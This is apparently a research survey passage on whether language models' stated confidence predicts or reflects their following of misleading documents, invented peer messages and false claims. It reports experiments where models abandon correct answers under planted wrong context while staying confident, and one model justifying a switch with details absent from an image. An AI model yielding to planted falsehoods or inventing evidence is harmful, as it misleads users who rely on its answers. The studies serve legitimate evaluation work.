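When stated confidence scores bunch near the top of the scale, one alternative is *self-consistency*, the share of repeated samples in which a model gives the same answer. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, found 995 questions that Qwen3-30B answered correctly in all 30 samples. When they added interfering text, such as messages in which other agents agreed on a wrong name, accuracy on these questions fell from 100% to 33.8%.

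That figure comes from a pilot, and accuracy fell less in the main tests on four models. In those tests, Xu and colleagues ranked the perfectly consistent answers by how well the model answered related questions. For a question about a vice-president of the International Mathematical Union, the related questions might cover the rest of that person's career. Under misleading messages from peers, accuracy fell by 11–19% for the 35% of answers ranked highest and by 23–29% for the 35% ranked lowest.

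Every answer in these tests had perfect self-consistency, yet some still changed under interference, so the score could not predict which ones. How well a model knew neighbouring facts provided information that the score did not. Self-consistency may still be useful when scores vary, since answers that appear in only half of the samples may be even more vulnerable to interference.

### Ratings taken after the document

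Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, asked models for the rating after showing them the document. The experiment used 200 questions from PopQA, a set of factual questions built from Wikidata. Half were about subjects with very many Wikipedia page views and half about subjects with very few. Each question had a false answer of a suitable type. The eight models were GPT-4o, Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V3, DeepSeek R1, and two versions each of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with and without extended reasoning.

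Each model answered each question in three settings. In the conflict setting, the conversation contained the model's answer from an earlier run, followed by a user message reporting a source that disagreed. In the document-only setting, the instructions told the model to answer from the document alone. In the own-knowledge setting, they told it to use its own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors. In all three settings, the model reasoned step by step, rated its confidence from 1 to 5, and then gave its final answer.

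The clearest result comes from conflicts about obscure subjects. Jeripity Venkata fitted a logistic regression that allows for repeated answers to the same question. The coefficient for confidence was −0.475 (p < 0.001), so each extra point on the confidence scale multiplies the odds of following the document by e^−0.475, or 0.62. If a model follows the document 80% of the time when it rates its confidence 2, the regression predicts 49% when it rates its confidence 5. Within this group, a subject's fame did not predict whether a model followed the document. Models that had known the fact beforehand gave somewhat higher ratings, but the correlation was only 0.134, which accounts for about 2% of the variation.

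This coefficient comes from comparing responses that took a false answer from the document with responses that gave the correct one, because a response counted as resisting only if it matched a correct answer. If a model wrongly believed that X directed a film, read a document naming Y, and still answered X, its response was scored as "neither", along with hedges and newly invented answers. The main analysis excluded all of these. The link between confidence and resisting may therefore partly reflect the known tendency of models to be more confident when they are right, rather than a tendency to stand by whatever they believe.

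"Neither" responses made up between 22% (Llama) and 51% (Gemini) of the conflicts about obscure subjects, so excluding them could have produced the link between confidence and resistance. Jeripity Venkata tested this by counting them as a third outcome. On obscure subjects, the average confidence rating was 2.98 for following, 3.70 for "neither" and 4.42 for resisting. The order was the same for famous subjects, so the link remains when these responses are included. But the "neither" group combines sensible hedges with cases where the model kept to a wrong answer, so its average doesn't show how confident models are in those wrong answers.

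### How pooling hides or creates a link

Jeripity Venkata also calculated one correlation per model between stated confidence and following the document, across all the settings and both groups of subjects. For six of the eight models, it was between −0.16 and −0.23, so they tended to follow the document more often when they were less confident. For Claude, it was −0.02 without extended reasoning and +0.01 with it.

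These pooled figures are hard to interpret because the rating changes meaning between settings. With instructions to use only the document, a model that writes "5" is rating its confidence in the document's answer, and the models followed in 98% of such cases. Adding these cases can bury a strong link, as an invented model shows:

| Setting | Confidence rating | Cases | Follows the document |
|---|---|---|---|
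| Conflict | 5 | 100 | 20 |
| Conflict | 2 | 100 | 80 |
| Document only | 5 | 200 | 200 |

The correlation between confidence and following the document is −0.60 in the conflict setting alone. Including the document-only cases shrinks it to −0.07, even though the model's behaviour in conflicts is unchanged. In the combined set, the model follows the document in 220 of 300 cases rated 5 for confidence and 80 of 100 rated 2.

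Pooling can also produce a correlation that is absent within each setting. Suppose another model always rates its confidence 3 in the document-only setting and follows the document every time, and always rates its confidence 5 in the own-knowledge setting and follows the document 20% of the time. The rating never varies within a setting, so it can't predict there whether the model will follow the document. With equal numbers of cases from the two settings, the pooled correlation between rating and following is −0.82.

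Claude's pooled correlation between stated confidence and following the document was zero, but this seems to hide a negative link. On obscure subjects, with the document-only setting left out, the correlation was −0.59. Jeripity Venkata attributes the pooled zero to the relation reversing with the instruction: when told to use its own knowledge, Claude often followed the document anyway and gave a high rating, which cancelled the negative link in the conflict setting.

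That can't be the whole explanation, because the −0.59 already includes the own-knowledge cases for obscure subjects. The rest of the drop must come from the document-only cases and the famous subjects. GPT-4o shows the same pattern, with −0.73 in the restricted set and −0.23 overall, and Jeripity Venkata does attribute GPT-4o's difference to these two sources. The pooled zero is therefore poor evidence that Claude's confidence is unrelated to its choices.

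The five-point scale also distorts the comparison between models. Gemini rated itself 5 in 91% of its responses, which left little variation to correlate with following the document. About 60% of all scored responses in the study followed the document. If that rate held for Gemini, and it followed the document every time it rated itself below 5, the correlation would be only about −0.26 (treating the rating as either 5 or lower). Its actual correlation of −0.21 may therefore be close to the strongest the scale allowed. Models also differ in how they use the scale. In conflicts about obscure subjects, Llama followed the document while rating itself 1 or 2 in 47% of cases, compared with 1% for Gemini.

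Because the model gave its rating after reasoning, it may have settled on an answer before rating it. Tran (2026) also found, in *Not One Belief*, that Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence fell as the user kept talking, even when the user only asked again and accuracy stayed flat. A low rating after a document may therefore partly reflect a longer conversation.

A confidence rating alone may not show whether Claude will follow a document. In one example, Claude was asked about the occupation of Tsutomu Seki, a Japanese astronomer, and given a document that called him a politician. In the conflict setting, Claude accepted that there might be another Tsutomu Seki who was a politician, and followed the document. In the own-knowledge setting, it gave the same facts about the astronomer but rejected the document. It rated its confidence 4 in both settings.

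### The setting matters more than certainty

Jeripity Venkata's companion study, *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, measured how much the setting affects whether models follow a document. It recorded no confidence ratings, so page views serve as a proxy. Claude followed 99.1% of documents shown alone but 85.1% after committing to an answer. The table splits the follow rates by fame for three of the five models. The last row comes from a smaller run of 100 questions.

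| Setting | Claude Sonnet 4.6: obscure / famous | GPT-5.5: obscure / famous | Llama 4 Maverick: obscure / famous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document alone | 100% / 99% | 99% / 99% | 95% / 72% |
| Prompt quotes the model's earlier answer | 98% / 91% | 99% / 99% | 82% / 53% |
| Model's earlier answer is its own turn in the conversation | 95% / 72% | 95% / 71% | 85% / 54% |
| Instruction to use own knowledge | 12% / 0% | 12% / 3% | 56% / 27% |

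For GPT-5.5, fame is linked to following only in the third setting, where the earlier answer appears in the conversation as the model's own turn. The gap there is 24 points. Quoting the same answer back to the model in a single prompt does not produce this link. Testing only the first two settings would therefore suggest that GPT-5.5's knowledge has no bearing on its choice.

The instruction affects the follow rate more than the subject's fame does. After the model had committed to an answer, the follow rate was 2 to 31 points lower for famous subjects than for obscure ones, depending on the model. The change of instruction described earlier, from answering from the document alone to answering from the model's own knowledge, lowered it by 29 to 94 points. A cut-off such as "the model will resist if its confidence is above 90%" therefore applies only to the prompt used to fit it.

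The effect of added text also depends heavily on whether it contains the right answer. Tran collected wrong answers that models had repeated when asked again, then supplied one retrieved sentence for each question. Sentences that contained the right answer corrected 67–76% of these errors, while sentences that lacked it corrected at most 12% under the main scoring. Sentences without the answer also overturned up to 70% of answers that had been right.

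### Popularity and semantic entropy as predictors

Page views are an attractive substitute for confidence because they are easy to look up and don't require the model to report anything. In *Three Regimes*, after the model had committed to an answer, each one-unit increase in log page views cut the odds of following the document by about 31–40%. The effect was uncertain for Gemini, which followed nearly every document in that setting.

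A model's confidence is distinct from the fame of the subject. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, confidence ratings were higher for famous subjects than for obscure ones, but among the obscure subjects the correlation between page views and confidence was −0.005. Within that group, confidence predicted whether the model followed the document, and fame didn't. Page views are counted for a whole subject, but a model may know one fact about an obscure film and not another.

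*Semantic entropy* is closer to a direct measure of the model's uncertainty. An experimenter samples several answers, groups those with the same meaning, and measures how widely the probability is spread over the groups. The entropy is low if all the samples name the same person in different words, and high if they name five different people. One would expect a model with high entropy to be easy to sway.

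Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024) found no such pattern in *DYNAMICQA*. They collected about 5,700 questions on *static* facts, which never change; *temporal* facts, which change over time; and *disputable* facts, on which sources disagree. They used the number of Wikidata edits to estimate how changeable a fact is, and tested three open models of about 7 billion parameters. Documents influenced the models most on static facts and least on changeable ones. Augenstein, a co-author, calls this result counter-intuitive, since retrieval is supposed to help most with facts that change.

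Jeripity Venkata quotes the study's correlations with persuasion as −0.27 for changeability, −0.10 for popularity and 0.003 for semantic entropy. Persuasion thus tended to be lower with more edits and slightly lower with greater popularity, and it had almost no correlation with entropy.

The way Marjanović and colleagues measured persuasion may account for some of this. Their score is a divergence, which grows with the distance between the model's spread of answers before and after reading, whether or not the model ends up giving the document's answer. Suppose there are only two possible answers, and a document leaves the model 95% sure of its claim. If the model started out 95% sure of the other answer, the divergence is 2.65. If it started at 50–50, the divergence is 0.83. The model ends up equally sure of the document's claim in both cases, but the score is three times as high when it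 was surer at the start. Static facts may look easy to override partly because models begin with firm answers to them, and the same effect could hide a link between entropy and context-following.

When *Three Regimes* tested changeability and popularity together on PopQA, the result was the opposite. Popularity strongly predicted following, while the number of edits, used to measure changeability, did not (p = 0.89). PopQA consists mostly of settled facts, such as who directed a film, and the edit count covered everything recorded about a subject, not just the fact in question. Popularity may therefore be the better predictor for settled facts and changeability for facts that shift, but neither has predicted following on both datasets.

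Nearly all of these figures also come from conflicts that researchers created. Augenstein reports that contradictions between a model's memory and a document are rare in text retrieved by a search tool, and that artificial datasets make models seem to resist documents more often than they do.

### Why a correlation is not enough

Even a strong correlation between confidence and resistance wouldn't show that models use their confidence to choose. Having learned a fact well could lead a model both to state high confidence and to resist the document, without either causing the other. *Three Regimes* has some evidence of such a common cause. When the prompt quoted Llama's earlier answer, Llama followed the document on 83% of the questions it had got wrong and 57% of those it had got right. The other four models showed no significant difference.

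Collecting the confidence rating before showing the model the document rules out the possibility that the choice produced the rating, but a common cause, such as how well the model knows the fact, could still explain both. Comparing only facts that the model knows equally well would help, but page views, correctness and edit counts are rough measures of knowledge, and differences they miss could still influence both the rating and the choice.

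Measures of confidence also conflict with one another. Tran recorded four of them on the same conversations with Qwen2.5-7B, and on some turns stated confidence fell while the probability of the answer's wording rose. Tran argues that measures which respond to different things can't all estimate a single underlying confidence. A negative slope for token probability in *ClashEval* is therefore weak evidence that *stated* confidence predicts resistance, and the null result for semantic entropy is equally weak evidence against it.

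This matters little for predicting which documents will mislead a model, as long as the prompt stays the same, but it matters to an engineer who hopes to make the model resist them longer by making it more confident in its answers. Doing so would require changing the model's confidence without changing its knowledge, which interventions such as those in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* attempt.

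## What happens to stated confidence after a model reads a document

Confidence may not predict which documents will change a model's answer, but it could still indicate afterwards that one did. A reader who sees only the final answer and its confidence would want the confidence to be lower whenever the answer came from a bad passage. Jeripity Venkata's conflicts about obscure subjects provide some evidence of this, since the average rating was lower when models followed the false document than when they resisted it. Experiments that compare confidence with and without the misleading text are less encouraging.

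### Answers change, but average confidence barely does

*Geometric Parrots* (Jawaid, Hanif and colleagues, 2026) tested ten vision-language models, which answer questions about images. A program drew each image and calculated the right answer from the same coordinates. The models answered one open-ended question per image, with a short justification and a confidence from 0 to 1. Each model then received its own reply again, followed by either replies from other models, three identical replies from invented peers, or a plain request for a final answer. The invented peers always contradicted the model, giving a plausible wrong answer if it had been right and the right answer if it had been wrong.

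GPT-5.6 Luna gave up 66% of its right answers when the invented peers contradicted it, compared with 5% when it only had to answer again. Yet its average confidence rose from 0.917 to 0.951. Across all ten models and three conditions, average confidence never changed by more than 0.079, and 24 of the 30 changes were smaller than 0.03.

Claude Sonnet 5's final confidence was almost the same after the invented peers' replies as after the plain request, even though the peers' replies raised the share of right answers it gave up by 47 percentage points. It averaged 0.671 after the replies and 0.677 after the plain request.

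These averages also include wrong answers that the peers corrected. Luna fixed 89% of its wrong answers after reading the invented replies. Higher confidence in those corrected answers would be justified, but it could hide drops in confidence on other questions. But in one case that Jawaid and colleagues describe, one model abandoned the right answer and another kept it, and both reported 0.99 confidence before and after. The model that switched justified its new answer by describing three holes that were not in the image.

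### Contradictory and irrelevant passages

Peer replies are only a rough stand-in for retrieved documents, which Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NAACL*, studied directly in four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each model received three Wikipedia passages per question and stated a confidence from 0% to 100%. The questions came from Natural Questions, HotpotQA, Bamboogle and StrategyQA (yes/no questions). Every model's average expected calibration error (ECE) was above 0.4 with each of the two search methods tested, and the worst reached 0.58.

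To find out how much the passages contributed, the researchers gave the models a passage containing the right answer, either alone or with two others. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the added passages, some of which supported wrong answers, some of which were on topic but unhelpful, and some of which were irrelevant. The table gives averages over the four benchmarks for Llama-3.1-8B. Each range covers the three possible positions of the passage with the right answer.

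| Passages supplied | ECE | AUROC for correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Right passage alone | 0.093 | 0.684 |
| Right passage and two on-topic but unhelpful ones | 0.139–0.145 | 0.574–0.590 |
| Right passage and two irrelevant ones | 0.162–0.164 | 0.533–0.564 |
| Right passage and two that support wrong answers | 0.445–0.525 | 0.431–0.599 |

Contradictory passages increased ECE the most. On the two benchmarks for which Liu and colleagues plot average confidence, confidence stayed about level when they added these passages, so the increase in ECE mostly reflects a fall in accuracy. Unhelpful and irrelevant passages raised average confidence, even though they didn't support any answer.

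The wording models use to express certainty may be no more responsive to evidence than their numerical confidence scores. *BLUFF-1000*, a benchmark for how models express uncertainty, used conflicting evidence to simulate poor retrieval. The seven systems it tested often failed to adjust how certain they sounded when the evidence got worse. *BLUFF-1000* presents this finding as preliminary.

Stated confidence can be accurate when the documents are good. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measures this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and correctness, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. When a Llama model gave its answer and confidence together, its Brier score was 0.445 with no documents and 0.042 with one supporting passage among 19 irrelevant ones.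 For a Qwen model on Chinese questions, the score fell from 0.477 to 0.124.

A model can get a low Brier score without judging documents well. If it always states 95% confidence and is right 97% of the time, it scores 0.03. The supporting passage may therefore have helped mainly by making the answers right, in which case the same high confidence would be badly wrong when a bad passage led the model to wrong answers.

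When given ten irrelevant passages and no supporting one, the models were strongly overconfident in the answers they gave, as measured by how often repeated samples agreed. They also refused questions they could have answered correctly without documents. Zhou and colleagues leave refusals out of their calibration scores because a refusal contains no answer to score. An average over a model's answers therefore leaves out any caution the model shows by refusing.

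### A single misleading document

A careful reader could notice that the passages in Liu and colleagues' test contradicted one another. *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* covers the harder case, where the only supporting text is false. GPT-4.1 mini rewrote passages from HotpotQA and Natural Questions to make them misleading but plausible. Three models of 7 to 12 billion parameters then answered each question 15 times with no context, with the correct passage, and with the misleading one.

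On questions that a model had mostly answered correctly on its own but mostly got wrong after reading a misleading passage, uncertainty stayed low and its distribution narrowed, even though the passage contradicted the model's earlier answers. Correct passages also lowered uncertainty on questions that the models had mostly got wrong before, so low uncertainty after reading did not distinguish helpful passages from harmful ones. A fourth model, gpt-oss-20B, was a partial exception, since its uncertainty stayed relatively stable under misleading context.

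The models did not state this uncertainty. The researchers calculated it from *logits*, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities for the next token:

uncertainty = K / Σ(a_k + 1)

The score uses the K highest logits, a_k, and a higher score means lower uncertainty. When asked who the US president was, Qwen2.5-7B answered "Joe Biden" with a top logit of about 31. When the prompt claimed that "Oliver Trump" had won the 2024 election, the model repeated the claim with a top logit of about 45.

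This measure differs even from token-probability confidence, because adding the same amount to every logit lowers the calculated uncertainty but leaves the token probabilities unchanged. The result is therefore evidence about the models' output scores, and the same models might have stated lower confidence if asked.

### Why confidence might not fall

One possible reason is that stated confidence depends heavily on whether an answer sounds plausible. Kim and Kang tested this by writing an answer into the model's reply and letting the model add only the probability. On average, the correct answer received just 0.056 more confidence than another model's wrong answer to the same question. The two received the same confidence in 46% of pairs, and the correct answer received less in 22%.

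Confidence dropped when an answer was clearly out of place, averaging only 0.183 for answers taken from a different question. But on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, replacing one accepted form of a correct answer with the standard form raised confidence by 0.114, about twice the difference in confidence between right and plausible wrong answers.

A document that names a believable wrong director may therefore supply an answer that the model would rate almost as highly as the right one. This is an inference, because Kim and Kang did not test models with documents. The models they tested also rated their own wrong answers 0.044 higher than other models' wrong answers, and about as high as the correct ones. If models similarly favor answers they have just adopted from a document, this would help keep their confidence high after they switch.

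Another possible reason is that extra text can raise confidence whatever it contains. Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, placed passages from Shakespeare's plays before mathematics problems. They took reasoning that Qwen3-32B had written, cut off the last 64 tokens, and asked the model for its confidence in the partial solution. Only the text before the problem and reasoning changed.

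| Text before the problem | Top confidence: reasoning written without added text | Top confidence: reasoning written after Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 41.2% |
| 128 tokens of Shakespeare | 68.0% | 48.2% |
| 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare | 90.4% | 85.4% |

Each percentage is the share of solutions to which the model gave the highest possible confidence. The effect was only 6 or 7 percentage points with 128 tokens, but much larger with 16,000, which is far more than a few short passages. The effect may therefore explain a modest rise in confidence after a short document, but not a large one.

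Longer context also reduced checking. When the researchers let the model continue from nearly finished reasoning, it stopped reasoning within 64 tokens in 21% of cases without Shakespeare in the context, and in 46% of cases with 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare. Words such as "wait" and "alternatively", which often introduce a check, became rarer. The model mentioned the plays only briefly in its reasoning, to dismiss them as irrelevant, so recognising that the text was irrelevant did not stop it from affecting the model's confidence.

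### When a rise in confidence is rational

High confidence after reading a false document can be reasonable, because a reader should take a document seriously if it looks reliable. As calculated earlier, if a model is 70% sure of Gus Trikonis on a two-option question and then reads a document naming David Nutter, and such documents are right 90% of the time, it should switch to Nutter and be 79% sure. Its confidence should rise even when the document is false. A test that uses only false documents would make this model look badly overconfident, although its confidence would be correct over the full mix of documents.

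This defence has a limit. To be surer of the document's answer than it was of its own, a model needs a document whose odds of being right exceed the square of its own odds:

r/(1 − r) > (p/(1 − p))²

When the memory answer has a 70% chance of being right (p = 0.7), the document must be right more than 84% of the time. At p = 0.9, it must be right more than 98.8% of the time. The requirement is at least as strict when there are more than two options.

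On average, Luna went from 92% sure of its own answer to 95% sure of a contradictory one. To justify that change, a single source would have to be right about 99.5% of the time. Three independent sources, each right 86% of the time, would also justify it on a two-option question. But the invented peers gave the same answer and justification word for word, which is a reason to treat them as copies of one source. Luna could also still check the image.

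The experiment with a single misleading document can't show whether the models' reliance on it was rational or a fault. The models had no information about how reliable the passage was, and the prompt for questions with sources told them to answer only from those sources. A model's low uncertainty might just apply to what the passage said, not to whether it was true.

Contradictory passages are a better test because a reader can see that something is wrong without knowing which passage to reject. If three passages give three different answers, at most one is right, and a reader with no other information has at most a one-in-three chance of choosing it. High confidence is justified only if the reader's memory strongly supports an answer.

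On yes/no questions, unlike open ones, both false passages must give the same wrong answer, so they outnumber the one correct passage. Llama's AUROC on StrategyQA with contradictory passages was between 0.29 and 0.40, so its wrong answers tended to have higher confidence than its right ones. A rational reader who trusted each passage equally would show the same pattern, so these results are weaker evidence of a fault than those from open questions.

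Irrelevant text provides the cleanest test. Shakespeare has no bearing on whether a solution to a mathematics problem is right, so reading it should not change a model's confidence, even if the model treats the text as fully reliable. The higher rating may happen to be closer to the truth, but the change still shows that confidence depends on something that should not affect it. Liu and colleagues also found that confidence rose with irrelevant passages, which is a fault for the same reason.

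For documents that do bear on the question, an experimenter could mix true and false ones in a known proportion, tell the model the proportion, and check calibration over the whole mix. The experimenter could also show the model, in separate sessions, two documents that look equally reliable, one that agrees with its prior answer and one that conflicts with it. In the Trikonis example, the model's confidence should be 95% after the agreeing document and 79% after the conflicting one. Equal confidence would suggest that the model had ignored its prior answer, unless it treated the documents as infallible.

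### Training models to lower their confidence

Liu and colleagues treat the problem as one that training can reduce. They propose three rules:

- If passages contradict each other, the model should answer from memory and state the confidence it would have had without them.
- If some passages are irrelevant, removing them should change neither the answer nor the confidence.
- If no passage helps, the model should again answer from memory.

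To produce training examples, each model wrote 16 responses to each of 6,000 HotpotQA questions with noisy passages. In each response, it classified every passage, applied the rules, and then gave an answer and a confidence. The researchers discarded responses that misjudged the passages or skipped the rules. For each question, they kept the response whose confidence was closest to 100% if its answer was right, or to 0% if it was wrong. After balancing the types of passage, they had 1,945 examples per model and fine-tuned each model on its own set.

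| Model | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.411 | 0.266 | 0.605 | 0.751 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.366 | 0.264 | 0.730 | 0.768 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.407 | 0.311 | 0.657 | 0.679 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.437 | 0.344 | 0.654 | 0.723 |

ECE fell by 0.109 on average but stayed above 0.25 for every model, a level that Liu and colleagues, citing Xiong and colleagues, consider unsatisfactory. AUROC rose for every model, which temperature scaling could not have achieved. Accuracy rose by 1 to 2 percentage points for three models and fell by about 5 points for Llama.

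Putting the rules in the prompt, with no training, achieved about half of the average reduction in ECE. However, it lowered AUROC for three of the four models, so their confidence was closer to their accuracy overall but worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Training on the answers and confidence scores without the reasoning about passages left both DeepSeek models with a higher ECE than before, which suggests that the reasoning matters.

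The paper also reports that ECE improved by 0.08 in an out-of-distribution test, which gave the models five passages instead of three on two of the same four benchmarks. This shows that the training still helps when the models read more text, but it is weak evidence that the training would help with new subjects or with the errors of a real search tool, since another model wrote the noise.

The rule for contradictions can also lead a model to discard useful evidence. One question asks which planet Maggie Simpson's alien father comes from. The correct passage gives Rigel VII, and two false ones give Blargon-7 and Omicron Persei 8. Before training, Llama answered Omicron Persei 8 with 80% confidence. After training, it detected the contradiction, disregarded the passages and answered "Xenon Prime", which none of them mention, with 10% confidence. The lower confidence is much more appropriate,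 but the answer is still wrong. Picking one of the three named planets at random would have been right one time in three, and the model could have done better than that with some indication of each passage's reliability.

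## Experiments that vary how certain the document claims to be

The passages about Maggie Simpson's father contradicted one another, and the prompt gave no hint of which to trust. Real documents often include one, such as "possibly" or "according to the census", and a search tool can add a reliability score. If an experimenter changes the hint but keeps the asserted fact the same, any consistent change in the model's answers must come from the hint. Comparisons of a model's confidence with its choices lack this control.

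### How a model can mishandle the hint

In the example below, a model answering a two-option question from memory would give each option 50%. It then reads a document that supports one option and has a label stating the document's chance of being right. By Bayes' rule, the model's confidence in that option should equal the number on the label. The table compares a careful reader with three invented models, each with a single fault.

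| Certainty on the label | Careful reader | Ignores the label | Misreads the label | Prefers the document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 80% | 35% | 50% |
| 50% | 50% | 80% | 50% | 80% |
| 80% | 80% | 80% | 65% | 94% |

The model that misreads the label moves every number halfway toward 50%. The model biased toward the document reads the label correctly, but then multiplies the odds of the document's answer by four.

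Testing several levels of certainty shows whether the response changes at all. A single level can't identify the fault, since two of the faulty models give the same answer at 50%. On a two-option question, a 50% label is especially useful because it gives no information about which option is correct, so a model that understands the label should not favor the document's answer. Numbers are also harder to misread than words such as "likely".

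The experimenter must also specify what the label's probability refers to. Suppose the choice is between Trikonis and Nutter, the model is 70% sure of Trikonis, and a note gives the document naming Nutter a 60% chance of being right. If the 60% already accounts for all the evidence, including what the model knows, the model should be 60% sure of Nutter and switch. If the 60% describes the source's track record, the model should combine it with its own knowledge, which leaves Nutter at 39%, and keep Trikonis. A test that counts only one of these responses as correct will mark the other as an error.

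### Obedience to a stated certainty

Shayegh and colleagues tested eight models for context-certainty obedience, which requires a model to match the certainty expressed in its context. The models had systematic trouble recalling their own knowledge, interpreting certainty and handling complex text. Matching the expressed certainty sounds more like accepting an overall verdict than weighing a track record. On that reading, a model that ends up 85% sure of Nutter after reading a note that gives 60% is 25 points too sure.

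The models had trouble recalling their own answers after reading an uncertain document. If a note gives Nutter only a 20% chance, the model should return to its own answer, Trikonis, but it has to recall that answer with the document still in its context. A model that can't do this may give the document's answer because it has little else to offer, which can look like a preference for the document.

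Jeripity Venkata found that quoting a model's earlier answer in the prompt made Llama follow documents less often but made no difference to GPT-5.5. This suggests that the answer from memory is sometimes available but unused.

Models can misinterpret the certainty a document expresses, as those in Shayegh and colleagues' test also did. In principle, this could make a model rely on the document too much, if it reads "likely" as "almost certain", or too little, if it reads "likely" as "perhaps".

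The models also trusted complex documents too much. This may be because a long text can contain one hedge and many unhedged statements, so the model has to work out how much of the text the hedge covers. Length itself may also matter, since long, irrelevant passages of Shakespeare raised Qwen3-32B's confidence. In either case, the excess trust depends on the text, so a preference of fixed size can't fully explain it.

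Shayegh and colleagues' three-part strategy reduced obedience errors by 25% on average without changing the models' weights, so part of the problem is how the prompt presents the document.

### Nineteen ways to say something false

*Navigating the Grey Area* (Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto, 2023) tested phrases of certainty and doubt in prompts. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* later extended the idea to 19 kinds of wording, which differ in grammatical form, cited source, certainty or tone.

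The researchers took 3,462 facts from PopQA and paired each with a false alternative of the same type. They wrote each false claim in all 19 ways, using ten templates for each kind of wording, which gave 65,778 claims. A model read one claim, such as "London is the capital of France", and then answered two yes-or-no questions, one asking whether Paris is the capital and the other whether London is. It counted as following the claim only if it said no to Paris and yes to London. The opposite answers counted as keeping to memory. Asking both questions guards against models that tend to say "no" whatever the question.

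The follow rate leaves out every other combination:

follow rate = followed / (followed + kept to memory)

Leaving out contradictory answers can make the rate higher than the share of claims that a model accepted, as with DeepSeek's "neither" replies. The researchers also dropped facts that a model got wrong without the claim, and models that knew fewer than 10% of the facts. That left 16 of the 18 models, from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 families.

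For each kind of wording, the researchers averaged its rank across the models and compared the average with what random shuffling would produce.

| Rank compared with chance | Kinds of wording |
|---|---|
| More persuasive | Speech to a child ("Okay sweetie, so …"), commands ("Remember that …"), formal tone, appeals to authority ("According to the World Factbook, …"), suppositions ("Suppose …"), emotional appeals |
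| Less persuasive | Counterfactuals ("If Berlin weren't …"), reports of someone's belief ("My brother believes …"), weak certainty ("might be"), questions ("Isn't London …?") |
| No significant difference | Plain statements, strong certainty ("definitely"), hearsay ("I've heard that …"), sarcasm, and five others |

Certainty had some effect, since "might be" made the models less likely to accept a claim, but "definitely" gave no significant advantage. Models may already treat a plain statement as fully certain, so "definitely" would add nothing. The test can't show whether this is true, because it compares each wording with the average of all 19, not with the plain statement. Ranks also don't show how large the differences are.

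Other results have little to do with certainty. Speech to a child expresses no more certainty than a plain statement, yet it ranked as more persuasive than chance. Sarcasm usually signals disbelief, but it did not rank significantly lower. Commands and suppositions are harder to judge, because a model that reads "Suppose London is the capital of France" and then answers "London" may be going along with the supposition, as the user asked.

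The yes-or-no format would also miss partial changes of belief. If a hedged claim lowered a model's confidence in Paris from 99% to 80%, and a confident one lowered it to 60%, the model could still answer "yes" to Paris both times. The follow rate would be zero for both wordings, even though the model had responded to them differently.

Larger Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models followed the false claims less than smaller ones. The researchers suggest that more parameters may store facts more firmly. Knowing more facts can't be the reason, because they tested each model only with claims about facts it had got right. The instruction-tuned Qwen3 models showed no such trend, and their follow rates stayed high at every size except when the wording varied the source of the claim.

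In Gemma 3 and the instruction-tuned Qwen3 models, the differences between the four groups of wordings also tended to grow with model size. Larger models may be more sensitive to how a claim is worded, or smaller models may accept so many claims that wording can make little difference.

*Instruction tuning* is further training that teaches a model to respond to requests instead of continuing text. It generally lowered the follow rate or left it about the same, although the tuned version of Qwen3-8B followed the claims 18.1% more than the untuned one. The paper attributes the effect to instruction tuning rewarding attention to instructions and examples in the prompt, but that would seem to lead to more following. A simpler possibility is that tuning also teaches models to correct users' mistakes.

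For Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B, tuning reduced context-following most in the group that contains "might be" and "definitely". The figure averages the two wordings, so the drop could come from either, and we can't conclude that tuned models discount hedged claims more.

All the claims in this study were false, and the models could already answer correctly. Under the Bayesian benchmark, a model that assigns 99% probability to Paris should reject London whether the text uses "might be", "definitely" or no marker of certainty. The study therefore shows which wordings make models more likely to abandon correct answers, but not whether a model gives a hedge the right weight when its own answer is uncertain.

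### What "likely" means to a model

A model can respond to a hedge and still take it to mean the wrong probability. *'Probably' doesn't mean the same thing to your AI* (Kejriwal, 2026) describes research which found that language models often use words such as "maybe" and "probable" differently from people. USC Viterbi's *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem* (2026) reports that chatbots use "likely" to mean an 80% probability, while people take it to mean 65%.

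Misreading a source's confidence by 15 points can change which answer a model gives. Suppose the model is 70% sure of Trikonis, and a source writes that Nutter is the likely director, where "likely" means a 65% chance of being right. On a two-option question, the odds in Nutter's favor are 0.80, so the model should keep Trikonis. If the model takes "likely" to mean 80%, the odds become 1.71 and it switches. This misreading changes the model's choice only when its confidence in Trikonis is between 65% and 80%.

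The 80% figure describes how chatbots use the word in their own writing, and they might interpret it differently when they read it in someone else's text. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) also examines how models put likelihoods into words, and its results differ widely by model. GPT-5.4 had a mean calibration score of 0.96 for describing how likely an event was, while Qwen3-32B scored 0.78 and Qwen3-4B scored 0.70. The other models were generally miscalibrated. On related tasks about expressing uncertainty, no model scored above 0.40, and Gemma3-4B scored as low as 0.07.

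The topic also affected how well most of the models matched words to likelihoods, with no consistent pattern across topics. GPT-5.4 was largely unaffected. If the same holds when models read hedges, misreadings would be hard to correct, because most models would need a separate table for each topic to convert words to probabilities.

### A claim and the evidence behind it

A percentage removes the ambiguity of "likely" but doesn't show how much evidence supports it. Suppose one report records one head in two tosses of a coin, and another records 20 heads in 40. Both suggest a 50% chance of heads on the next toss, but a few more heads should change the first estimate much more than the second.

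Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, call the current prediction the *content* of a belief. Its *weight* is the number of new observations that the prediction is worth. A reader with no initial view who has seen k heads in n tosses should give the next toss a probability of heads of
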